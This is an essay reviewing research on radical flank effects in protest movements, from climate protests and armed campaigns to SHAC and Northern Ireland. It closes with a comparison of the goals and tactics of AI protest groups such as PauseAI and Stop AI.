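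Officials may, however, be less influenced than the public in some of these ways. A councillor who has dealt with river pollution for ten years already knows what a filter costs and what other towns require, so a demand for closure should do little to change what she considers moderate. She also has to face the voters, and if the demand makes them suspicious of everyone who complains about the river, she has a reason to avoid the River Association even if she trusts it herself.

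The effect on officials probably depends more on whether the radicals might win. Sanders, who won 22 states and territories in the 2016 primaries, gave other Democrats a reason to offer something short of Medicare for All. A letter-writing group with forty members and no candidate gives a council much less reason to compromise. Researchers could test this by asking legislators whether they would sponsor a modest bill, shown either alone or beside a more radical one, and varying how likely the radical bill seemed to pass.

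## What do disruptive tactics do when the goals are held steady?

Suppose Close the Plant drops its demand for closure and asks only for a filter, as the River Association does. Its members could still choose among very different tactics. One of them could go on hunger strike outside the town hall, which would harm only her. They could block the plant's gates, which would reduce the company's output, or they could block the high street, which would disrupt the morning for shopkeepers and drivers. They could also cut the plant's power cable or beat up its manager.

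These tactics range from harm to the protester, through disruption and property damage, to violence against other people. They aren't strictly in order of severity, since hunger strikers sometimes die and few people die in blockades. But who is harmed should matter to the moderates. Onlookers will probably judge a group more harshly for hurting strangers than for going hungry, and a target has a reason to concede only if the disruption affects it. Blocking a high street doesn't affect the plant unless residents get angry at the plant rather than the protesters.

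Researchers have used "radical tactics" for very different parts of this range:

| Study | Milder tactics | More radical tactics | Who bears the extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandy and Hiatt | Formal objections to a licence | Public protests | Mainly the regulator, in reputation |
| Joly and colleagues | A demonstration in a park | A blockade of the street beside it | Drivers |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate study | Marches and teach-ins | Property damage, and stones and bottles thrown at cars | Companies and their employees |
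| Chenoweth and Schock | Strikes, sit-ins and other unarmed resistance | Armed attacks | Opponents and bystanders |

Grandy and Hiatt would count a peaceful march as radical, while Simpson and colleagues would count it as moderate. Chenoweth and Schock class even a nationwide strike among the milder tactics.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 to make the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 11 November that year, its members blocked the M25 by climbing onto the gantries above it, often alone or in pairs.

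Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance, so it used the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November and the same people again from 14 November. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. The moderate organisation was Friends of the Earth, a charity that relies on petitions and legal challenges.

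Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, and the share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone proves little, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November. Social Change Lab therefore checked whether people who had learnt more about Just Stop Oil in the meantime had also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. They had. Each extra step on a four-point scale of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support (p = 0.007). But average awareness rose by only 0.21 steps, from 2.71 to 2.92, so it can account for a rise in support of about

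0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points,

or a third of the actual 0.06. COP27 may explain the rest, though the protests may also have influenced people who already knew Just Stop Oil well.

People who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and COP27. Social Change Lab replies that these people should then have become keener on climate policies too. Support for climate policies rose overall but, if anything, slightly less among people who had learnt more about Just Stop Oil. The reply is fair, but some people may have warmed to Friends of the Earth first and then taken more notice of other climate groups. Social Change Lab also acknowledges that presenting the two organisations back to back in its survey may have increased the contrast between them.

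Nature Sustainability later published the research as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues' *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). The wording "linked to" is about right. The Climate Emergency Fund, which gives money to disruptive climate groups, is less careful in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). It presents a rise from 50.4% to 53.7% as evidence of the flank effect, without mentioning COP27. Those figures also refer only to support for Friends of the Earth's goals, which is one part of Social Change Lab's measure.

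### A demand that few people knew

The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, described the two groups' goals in nearly the same way. It presented both organisations as protecting the environment and distinguished them mainly by their methods. It also included questions about policies that both supported, such as an end to new oil and gas licences.

But most people did not know what Just Stop Oil wanted. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, report a survey of 250 people in July 2023, of whom 83% had heard of the group. Only 17 people knew that it wanted to stop new oil or fossil fuel production, not end all fossil fuel use immediately. The sample was not representative, but the group's name makes the mistake easy to make. Many of the people YouGov questioned in 2022 probably thought Just Stop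 Oil was radical in its goals as well as its tactics. If so, the surveys can't show whether its perceived goals or its tactics helped Friends of the Earth.

The disruption partly caused the confusion. Only about 14% of the newspaper articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. Even the Guardian, which covered the group more fairly than most papers, stated the group's demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023. By then, journalists were writing mostly about the protests and how to stop them. A tactic can therefore change what people believe a group wants, so participants may perceive different goals even when researchers keep the goals constant in a questionnaire.

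Opponents also tried to make moderates look like radicals. After the Labour Party promised to ban new licences, Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In the summer of 2023, opposition to a ban overtook support for it, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute this shift to the government's arguments about energy security. By February 2025, opinion was roughly back where it had started. They find no discernible effect of Just Stop Oil itself on opinion about licences, and they say the survey evidence around real events supports a flank effect only "to a very small extent".

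### Blocked streets and spray paint

An experiment can keep the demand fixed because the researchers write the news reports. In June 2023, Joly and colleagues asked 1,698 people in Germany to read a report of an invented climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, in another they blocked the adjacent street, and in a third they blocked the street and a driver tried to drag one of them away.

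On a scale from 1 to 11, readers rated the protesters' actions at 8.0 when they stood in the park, 5.9 when they blocked the street and 5.6 when the driver intervened. The blockade had no detectable flank effect, positive or negative. Support for the demands, feelings about the more moderate climate group Fridays for Future, and willingness to vote for each of the main parties were the same in all three versions.

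A small effect could still exist. With about 566 readers per version and a correction for multiple comparisons, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that Simpson and colleagues found. The readers were volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and leaned left. They also already had firm ideas about climate protesters. Of those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23% later said the activists had blocked the street.

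The large French experiment, which found no gain for a more moderate group, is harder to dismiss. Participants either read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, or were in a control group. If the researchers divided them evenly, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* also reports that support for the activists, and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, fell further as the actions became more extreme. The experiment varied what the activists did, but the actions also differed in whether they harmed a company or passengers.

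Jarren Nylund and his colleagues separated those two kinds of harm. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), they ran two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about climate activists who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a building and defaced it with spray paint. The building was either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop or shopping centre.

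The blockade and paint made the activists who used them seem more immoral and reduced support for those activists. In the British experiment, the tactics also made participants more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it. Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that support for the wider climate movement fell.

To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether the activists targeted the fossil fuel company or the shoppers. Nylund suggests that participants may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people too. The result counts against Social Change Lab's suspicion that onlookers forgive disruption when it falls on the target. Social Change Lab's polling found no negative effect on support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, with more people and less disruption to the public than in the later M25 protests. But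 that comparison involves two different campaigns, and even the negative trend after the M25 protests could have been due to chance.

Both of Nylund's experiments kept the cause constant, but they combined a blockade with property damage, so they can't show the effect of either tactic alone. Participants also judged the movement as a whole rather than a named moderate organisation, which leaves open whether a group like Friends of the Earth would have benefited.

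### The activist's dilemma

Disruptive tactics usually make a radical flank less popular. Berglund and colleagues report that only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters viewing it favourably.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, tested this in six experiments. They defined extreme protest actions as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Such actions reduced participants' support for the movements that used them. The researchers found that observers thought the actions immoral and so felt less emotional connection to the movement, which led them to identify with it less and support it less. The dilemma is that the same actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

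Disruptive tactics reduced support for activists even among people who agreed with their cause. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) reports that conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted the same way to anti-Trump protesters who had blocked the road to one of his campaign events. Many activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally believed that doing so would win popular support.

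In five of the six experiments, people who reacted badly to the tactics also became less supportive of the movement's central aim. Joly and Nylund found no such drop, and Nylund suggests that people keep supporting climate action whatever they think of the protesters because climate change is now so widely recognised as a problem. But support for climate policies fell in the French experiment, which was also about climate change.

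Some of this disagreement may come from whether researchers asked about concern for a problem or support for a specific solution, since concern may rise while support falls. Clara Vandeweerdt, whose work the University of Copenhagen (2025) describes, found that people ranked climate change as a more important issue after seeing coverage of disruptive protests, but some became less inclined to support the particular measure the activists wanted. In one of her examples, activists blocked a road to protest against new motorways, and people who saw the protest became more likely to support new motorways. The German result doesn't fit this explanation, since support for the activists' demands held up, but the sample leaned left and participants may have already made up their minds.

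This is a particular problem for moderates whose flank is radical only in its tactics, because they share its demand. If Close the Plant and the River Association both want a filter, residents who turn against the filter because Close the Plant blocked the high street also turn against the Association's policy. The Association might gain members because it looks reasonable, yet find the filter harder to win. If the flank had radical goals, some of the backlash would fall on a demand the moderates had never made.

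All these experiments measured reactions to one or two short texts. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports weak average effects on British readers of a single article, and says these effects might accumulate or fade. Nobody knows which, and seeing three years of headlines about Just Stop Oil is very different from reading one article.

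### Armed groups beside unarmed campaigns

The evidence on violence comes mainly from campaigns to bring down governments or win independence. The unarmed campaigns that Chenoweth and Schock studied succeeded less often when an armed group was active, though chance could explain the difference. They found no benefit from armed groups in any version of their analysis.

Chenoweth and Schock's definition of success may be part of the reason. They counted a campaign as a failure unless it achieved everything it demanded within a year of its peak, but a positive flank effect is often a limited success. Belgioioso and colleagues, who counted partial gains, did find that terrorism on the fringe helped some campaigns, though only hierarchical ones.

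Armed groups seem to do their damage mainly by keeping people at home. Chenoweth and Schock estimate that an armed group goes with a fall of 1.08 in the natural logarithm of the number of participants, after allowing for population. Since

e^(−1.08) ≈ 0.34,

campaigns with an armed group had only about a third as many participants as the others. That is a wider gap than the rounded averages of 50,000 and 100,000 suggest. But the estimate rests on 61 campaigns, and its margin of error runs from about one-seventh to five-sixths.

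We can combine this with another of their results to see how much lower turnout might matter. In a model with participation included, each increase of 1 in the logarithm of participants raises the log-odds of success by 0.362. A campaign with a 60% chance of success has odds of 1.5. If an armed group reduced turnout by the estimated amount, the odds would become

1.5 × e^(0.362 × −1.08) ≈ 1.01,

which is a chance of about 50%. Lower turnout could therefore account for most of the gap between the 60% success rate of campaigns without an armed group and the 46% rate of those with one. This is a rough calculation, because the two estimates come from different subsets of the campaigns. It also assumes that armed groups reduce turnout, and not the reverse.

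A study of the French Yellow Vests offers some support for the idea that violence comes first. The movement began in 2018 with large, peaceful protests organised online. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) argue that social media helped moderates gather but also let radicals coordinate violence, which drove the moderates away. They attribute half of the movement's later radicalisation online to the departure of moderates rather than to individuals becoming more extreme. However, the Yellow Vests wanted many different things, so their goals were hardly constant.

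All the unarmed campaigns in Chenoweth and Schock's data had sweeping goals, but the armed groups active alongside them could have different ones. In 29 of the 48 campaigns with an armed group, the group had emerged from within the campaign and probably shared its main aim. In the other 19 the group was separate, and the researchers counted any armed group active in the country. In the Philippines, for example, the communist guerrillas wanted a revolution, while the unarmed opposition wanted Marcos gone and fair elections. The guerrillas were radical in both goals and tactics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of violence.

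Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, came closer to isolating the effect of tactics by studying only armed flanks that pursued the same goals as the campaign. She used NAVCO 2.0, a later version of the dataset that follows campaigns year by year. States were more likely to repress campaigns with such a flank, and repressed them more severely. Fewer people took part after the repression, but the flank did not necessarily slow the campaign's overall progress. The broad pattern was therefore the same when goals were held constant, with a clear drop in participation and no clear effect on the outcome.

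Repression can also spread to moderates when the disruption is peaceful. British politicians cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, although Berglund and colleagues note that public support for such laws preceded the group. In February 2022, 63% of people supported making it a crime to block roads or hold slow marches. Such a law could well affect the River Association, which might hold a slow march even if it never sat in a road. Mentioning Just Stop Oil seems to make people harsher. In 2023, only 29% thought prison was the right punishment for a disruptive but non-violent protest such as blocking a road. In a 2024 survey about Just Stop Oil activists, a majority welcomed their long sentences.

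### Licences for hydroelectric plants

Grandy and Hiatt studied how protests affect regulators' decisions, using 778 licence applications for American hydropower plants. Regulators had approved 88% of the applications by the end of the study, so the researchers measured how long approval took. Newspapers had reported protests over 16% of the plants, and opponents had used both protests and formal objections for 12% of the licences.

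They used a model of the form

log t = Xβ + z,

where t is the time to approval, X stands for the features of the application, β measures each feature's effect and z is random error. A coefficient b therefore multiplies the waiting time by e^b. Where state regulators had wide discretion, the coefficient for combining protests with objections was 0.641, which multiplies the wait by 1.90. On an average wait of 1,695 days, that is about four extra years. Where regulators had little discretion, the coefficient was −0.401, and approval came 33% sooner. Over all the applications together, the combination had no significant effect.

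In states that gave officials wide discretion, neither protests nor objections had a detectable effect by themselves. In states that gave them less, objections alone slowed licensing, but adding protests seems to have reduced that effect. Grandy and Hiatt explain that officials bound by detailed laws can blame the politicians who wrote them, and the politicians can dismiss everyone involved as extremists.

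The negative result rests on only about 22 applications, if 12% of the 187 in the low-discretion group faced both tactics. Grandy and Hiatt measured discretion by how far a state's laws protected private property from regulation, and conservative states may have more of these laws. But they controlled for the parties in power and for environmental voting records, and found the same pattern when they measured discretion by the number of agencies involved.

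The goals varied along with the tactics. Protesters generally wanted regulators to refuse a licence, and some in 2016 wanted existing dams breached. Formal objections could be much milder, such as a request to protect the river's other uses. An official who delayed a licence may have been worried by the protest itself or by its demands. The study also counted an ordinary protest as a radical flank, so the tactics did not have to be as disruptive as a motorway blockade.

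### Hunger strikes

Researchers have apparently never measured the flank effect of a hunger strike. The nearest evidence is a 2019 laboratory study by Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch, which Joly and colleagues summarise. Participants who read that a rebel group used hunger strikes or demonstrations thought better of it than participants who read nothing about its tactics. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference, and terrorism reduced support. These results match a ranking of tactics by who bears the harm, but the participants judged the group itself rather than a moderate ally.

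Other research examines whether hunger strikers get what they want. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* (2023) has chapters on how prisoners negotiate during strikes and how effective the strikes are. But a prisoner's success is weak evidence of what happens to moderates outside, and prison hunger strikes clearly differ from those activists have held outside AI companies.

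By Feinberg and colleagues' definition, a hunger strike is barely an extreme tactic, because it harms nobody else and disrupts little. The theory therefore suggests that the flank would lose less support through a hunger strike than by blocking roads. But if onlookers admire the striker, the moderates may not gain much from the contrast, though they might gain by assimilation, as people extend their sympathy to the whole movement. No experiment has tested these guesses.

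A hunger strike may also put pressure on the target. Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, a guide for activists, describes a dilemma in which the target must give in or look like a heartless villain. A striker with one modest demand can promise to eat again once the target meets it, so d is close to 1 in the condition for conceding, c < d × T. But T is mostly damage to the target's reputation, so it is close to zero if few people notice or care.

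The best-known modern case is the 1981 hunger strike in Northern Ireland, in which ten republican prisoners died over demands that included the right to wear their own clothes. One of them, Bobby Sands, won a seat in the British Parliament during the strike. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), then began to contest elections seriously, and by 1983 it had 13.4% of the vote, against 17.9% for the moderate nationalists of the Social Democratic and Labour Party. In 1985 the British and Irish governments signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement, partly to strengthen those moderates. This looks like a positive flank effect, but it is hard to separate the effect of the hunger strike from that of the IRA's killing of soldiers, police officers and civilians throughout those years.

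## How do moderates affect radicals?

The British and Irish governments also hoped that the Anglo-Irish Agreement would hurt Sinn Féin by showing nationalist voters that moderates could get results. At the 1987 general election, Sinn Féin's share of the vote fell to 11.4%, while the Social Democratic and Labour Party's rose to 21.1%. The agreement may explain some of this, though feelings about the hunger strike may also have cooled in the six years since.

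If Sinn Féin did lose votes because the moderates succeeded, that was a *moderate flank effect*, which is any effect, good or bad, that moderates have on radicals in the same movement. The term is rare and has no settled definition. Haines defines flank effects only as effects of radicals on moderates, and Dillard's *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects* also covers only that direction. Gupta's table records whether the radicals gain or lose, but few researchers have followed her.

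Recent work also looks only at how radicals affect moderates. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. A burst of coverage of the radical group Last Generation was associated with more favourable treatment of the moderate group Fridays for Future in the articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but with less favourable comments on right-leaning ones. These patterns did not appear over longer periods. The study did not examine whether coverage of Fridays for Future changed opinions of Last Generation.

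### What moderates can give and take away

Moderates often have money, lawyers and audiences that radicals need. In the early 1960s the Southern Regional Council, fourth of seven on Haines's scale, collected foundation money for its Voter Education Project and passed some of it to CORE and SNCC. Lawyers from the Legal Defense and Educational Fund defended students arrested at sit-ins. Moderates also helped give SNCC an audience of about 250,000 people at the March on Washington in August 1963. In return, SNCC's chairman, John Lewis, had to soften his speech. He did so after the Catholic archbishop of Washington threatened to pull out and A. Philip Randolph, the march's director, pleaded with Lewis.

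Moderates can supply radicals with recruits as well. A resident might join the River Association to sign a petition, lose patience after two years and switch to Close the Plant. The Association might also persuade a councillor to hear Close the Plant's case.

But the Association could do a lot of damage to Close the Plant. People who sit down in front of lorries may look worse next to people who write polite letters than next to other blockaders. If the Association wins its filter, some of Close the Plant's members may decide that the river is clean enough and stop protesting. If it condemns the sit-ins, the local paper can report that even other protesters disapprove. The Association may also make repression easier, because a council that is already talking to it can have Close the Plant's members arrested without seeming indifferent to the river.

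Most of this is conjecture. The part with the best experimental evidence is the unflattering comparison.

### Three newspaper articles

Simpson and colleagues could not test whether moderates make radicals look worse, because their participants rated the radical flank before reading about the moderates. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used a design that measures effects in both directions. They gave each participant one of three invented newspaper articles about a main group and a smaller flank group:

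| Article | Main group | Flank group |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Peaceful | Peaceful |
| Mixed | Peaceful | Violent |
| Violent | Violent | Violent |

The nonviolent and mixed articles described the peaceful main group in exactly the same words. If readers of the mixed article liked that group more, the violent flank must have been the reason. This comparison measures the effect of radicals on moderates.

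The mixed and violent articles described the violent flank identically, so the difference in its ratings between the two measures the effect of moderates on radicals. Comparing the flank's ratings in the nonviolent and mixed articles would not isolate this effect, because the flank is violent only in the mixed article and readers would mostly be reacting to that.

The 485 participants in the British study read about PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, two groups protesting against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food at its events. In its peaceful version, PlanetVeg held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent SuperGreens harassed people who showed no interest in their petition, and a security guard was hurt at their demonstration.

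The American study had 455 participants and was about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County. When Green Uintah was peaceful, it held a demonstration and hung banners outside fracking companies. When Stop Fracking was violent, it rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment. In both studies the two groups had the same goal, so the flank was radical only in its tactics.

Participants said on a seven-point scale whether they would join each group's protests, give it money or share its posts. These are the average ratings of each group beside one that behaved as it did, and in the mixed article:

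| | Beside a similar group | In the mixed article | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| British moderates | 3.36 | 4.12 | +0.50 |
| British radicals | 2.07 | 1.86 | −0.19 |
| American moderates | 3.56 | 3.83 | +0.16 |
| American radicals | 2.70 | 1.91 | −0.54 |

Averaged across the two studies, the presence of moderates reduced support for the radicals by about 0.36 standard deviations. The radicals clearly lost support in the United States, but chance could explain their loss in Britain (p = 0.140). The moderates' gain was clear only in Britain, and chance could explain it in the United States (p = 0.156).

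Dasch and colleagues offer one possible reason for the difference. The American article, unlike the British one, said that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics. A split draws attention to what the groups disagree about. SuperGreens also had less support to lose, since readers of the violent article already rated it near the bottom of the scale.

Some of the other ratings suggest a contrast effect on the radicals. Americans rated Stop Fracking as more extreme beside peaceful protesters (6.11) than beside rioters (5.80), and identified with it less (2.07 versus 2.94). British participants rated the moderate group, PlanetVeg, as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 versus 2.08), yet supported it more. This does not fit Simpson and colleagues' explanation that moderates gain support because they look milder.

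The American radicals lost 0.88 points among people with strong environmental sympathies and 0.45 among people with weak ones. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.150). If it is real, moderates harm radicals most among the people most likely to join them.

Dasch and colleagues also report that both effects appear in both countries once they control for each person's support for the other group.

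However, controlling for support for the main group makes the result for the radical flank less trustworthy. People who like one group tend to like the other, and the main group was far more popular in the mixed article than in the violent one. After the adjustment, the flank would seem to have lost support in the mixed article even if its ratings had not changed.

No participant in either study read about a radical group on its own, so the experiments show only what changes when a violent group appears beside a peaceful group instead of another violent one. Perhaps a second group of rioters made Stop Fracking's riot look more normal. If so, the radicals did worse beside moderates because they lost that benefit, not because the moderates harmed them. In the river town, it would be more useful to know whether Close the Plant would be better off if the River Association didn't exist.

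### The replication

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and did not find the moderates' gain again. Support for PlanetVeg was only 0.03 standard deviations higher when SuperGreens was violent (p = 0.86), and identification with PlanetVeg was no higher.

With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations either way. The result counts against a gain as large as the original 0.50, but the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.14, the size that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British participants, and most of them ticked only one answer on a reading check that asked for all the correct answers.

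Kane left out the violent article to get the most statistical power from a small sample, so the replication says nothing about the effect on radicals. That effect would have been fairly cheap to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.54 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.54² ≈ 54

readers for each article, or 108 in all. Kane had more than that. The original plan had been to repeat the American study, but Kane calculated that detecting the moderates' much smaller gain there would take 615 people per article.

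### Moderates as a bridge

Outside experiments, moderates not only provide a comparison but also link radicals to other parts of a movement. In *Waves of Contention*, Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015) divided the organisations in the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements into radical, moderate and conservative. "Conservative" here describes an organisation's place within its movement, not its party politics. The conservative flank helped to connect the movement with state officials, and the moderates linked that flank to the radicals.

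On this account, a radical group that loses the moderates may also lose its access to government. Robnett and colleagues found that moderates and conservatives benefited from distancing themselves after the state had made concessions or protest had passed its peak, provided the state was not repressing the movement. By then, the radicals' supporters may already be drifting away. But the finding concerns what the moderates gained, so the radicals' loss is an inference. The same is true of the Texas women's movement, where Chenoweth and Schock describe how a public break helped the moderates but not how it affected the women they broke with.

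Something similar happened inside ACT UP, the AIDS group famous for disrupting government offices and the New York Stock Exchange. By the early 1990s, some of its New York members had become experts on drug trials and were meeting regularly with government scientists. In 1992, some of them left to form the Treatment Action Group, which concentrated on research policy. ACT UP shrank in the following years. Losing some of its best-informed members must have weakened it, but many others were dying or exhausted, and effective drugs arrived in 1996.

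### The campaign against Huntingdon

The most detailed evidence comes from Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign that began in Britain in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contract animal-testing company. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) distinguishes an above-ground faction, which demonstrated and wrote letters, from an underground one, which made threats, damaged property and set fire to cars. Both wanted the company closed, so the underground was a tactic-radical flank. The above-ground activists were moderate only by comparison, since some protested outside people's homes.

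The underground relied on the above-ground faction for information. An organisation called SHAC UK did most of the research on the company, selected targets and circulated the details. Underground cells then decided for themselves what to do.

For a time this partnership also made the underground less violent. In the 1980s and 1990s the most militant British animal activists had contaminated products and sent letter bombs. SHAC began with protest camps and civil disobedience, which got results. One former activist recalled that about ten people protested at a champagne reception for investors, and someone kicked over a table. The firm then cut its ties with Huntingdon. While such small actions worked, underground activists saw little need for bombs.

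More than 250 companies eventually broke with Huntingdon, which came within hours of bankruptcy in 2001 before the Bank of England stepped in. According to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, a summary of Ellefsen's *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018), Huntingdon executives said their partners left mainly because they feared the radicals. The same fear led to a harsh state response, which fell mostly on the above-ground organisers because they were easier to find and had not disowned the underground.

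In May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They arrested SHAC UK's founders and 27 other people, and prosecutors charged fifteen of those arrested with conspiracy to blackmail. Both lawful and unlawful protests declined in Britain between 2006 and 2010, and the campaign ended in 2014. Faunalytics attributes the underground's decline to the loss of the above-ground movement and its public support. Ellefsen and Busher add that without direction from above ground, the underground had no realistic chance of closing the company.

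This is good evidence that the radicals depended on the moderates, but weaker evidence that prosecuting the moderates stopped the radicals. Trials showed that some people in SHAC UK had also taken part in underground actions, so the arrests removed radicals directly. The decline also began in 2006, before the raids. Ellefsen (2016) traces the campaign's collapse to changes in activists' legal opportunities in *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC*. Most of the twenty activists whom Ellefsen and Busher interviewed had worked above ground, and people in that position might overrate their importance to the underground.

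At first, repression had the opposite effect. One former organiser remembered that direct action became more frequent and more serious as the authorities clamped down on open protest. Ellefsen (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression*, likewise found that repression discouraged lawful protest while pushing some activists towards radicalism. In 2009, attacks on SHAC's targets in mainland Europe increased, and some involved explosives.

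Moderates may also have restrained the underground just by being part of the same campaign. When attackers beat Huntingdon's chief executive with a pickaxe handle in 2001, SHAC UK's spokeswoman condemned them, and such assaults remained rare. In 2004 another underground group stole the remains of a guinea-pig breeder's mother-in-law from her grave. This got the farm to agree to stop breeding the animals, but nobody repeated the tactic. Ellefsen and Busher think that activists held back partly because they knew worse violence would lose the above-ground campaign public sympathy. They did not ask about restraint directly in their interviews, but inferred this from what activists said about strategy.

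The factions described so far all worked together. Faunalytics reports that where moderates and radicals compete, each progresses largely independently of the other. A radical group that gets no research, recruits or cover from the moderates loses less when they disappear.

### Partial reform and larger goals

SHAC's underground and the violent groups in the experiments used radical tactics. A group with radical goals may face a different danger, that a partial reform will satisfy its supporters.

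Suppose 120 of Close the Plant's 200 members joined because the river stinks, and the other 80 object to having a chemical plant in the town at all. Once the River Association wins its filter, the 120 have what they wanted and leave, but the remaining 80 are no closer to closing the plant. If Close the Plant had held its sit-ins only to demand a filter, it might lose all 200 members, but only because it had won. So a shrinking membership is a poor measure of harm to a tactic-radical flank.

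Many radicals worry about this kind of absorption. Some animal advocates who want to end all use of animals oppose campaigns for larger hen cages, because they fear that shoppers will buy the eggs with a clear conscience and stop listening to arguments against using animals at all. This fear is plausible, but the historical evidence is mixed. American lawmakers granted married women property rights partly to steer feminists away from larger demands, yet the campaign for the vote grew and won a constitutional amendment in 1920.

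In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organisations he had suppressed. The party's candidates could still stand for election, and their share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to almost 20% in 1890. Workers may have given Bismarck less credit for the reforms because he was persecuting their party. A moderate workers' party that had won the same insurance might have taken more votes from the Social Democrats.

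The unflattering comparison, however, may matter more for tactics. A reader doesn't need a second organisation to see that ending all meat-eating would be a big change, because she can compare it with what she eats. She probably knows less about how protesters usually behave, so she learns more from seeing a peaceful group beside a violent one. This is also conjecture. Researchers could test it by adapting Dasch and colleagues' three articles so that every group used petitions and only the demands varied, but no one seems to have run that experiment.

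Sinn Féin's later history fits the idea that comparison with moderates had hurt the party because of its methods rather than its goal. Both Sinn Féin and the more moderate Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) wanted a united Ireland. Sinn Féin still had that goal when it first overtook the SDLP at the 2001 general election, four years after the IRA renewed its ceasefire.

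## How do AI protest groups differ in goals and in tactics?

Stop AI, the most disruptive of the groups that protest against AI companies, grew out of a disagreement over methods. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI, an older group, and wanted to break the law to draw attention to the dangers of AI. PauseAI says its leaders would not allow this, and the two men started Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks it as the most radical of these groups.

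PauseAI and Stop AI both fear that companies will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most mental tasks, or of the superintelligence that might follow it. PauseAI calls for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". Stop AI wants a permanent and binding international ban on developing AGI or superintelligence, according to Farahn Morgan (2026), who met its members for the magazine UnHerd. Stop AI is therefore more radical than PauseAI in its goals as well as its tactics. If Stop AI helped or harmed PauseAI, it would be hard to tell whether its goals or its tactics were responsible.

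Other AI protests combine goals and tactics differently:

| | Conventional tactics | Disruptive or extreme tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrower demands** | Encode, a youth advocacy group that lobbies for laws such as one making AI companies publish their safety plans | Michaël Trazzi's 2025 hunger strike for a promise to stop if rivals did; Elliot Callender's 2026 hunger strike, which a warning label could end |
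| **Sweeping demands** | PauseAI's rallies; the "Freeze AI" walkout of October 2026; a lawsuit of November 2026 to stop new models | Stop AI's blockades for a permanent ban |

### A freeze by lawful means

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, mostly holds small rallies outside AI companies' offices. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, doesn't hold demonstrations. It is best known for getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

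On 20 October 2026, activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI. The rallies were organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched that August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United and the Women's March. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. It describes their demand as a pause while the public and Congress set rules, which is closer to PauseAI's goal than to Stop AI's.

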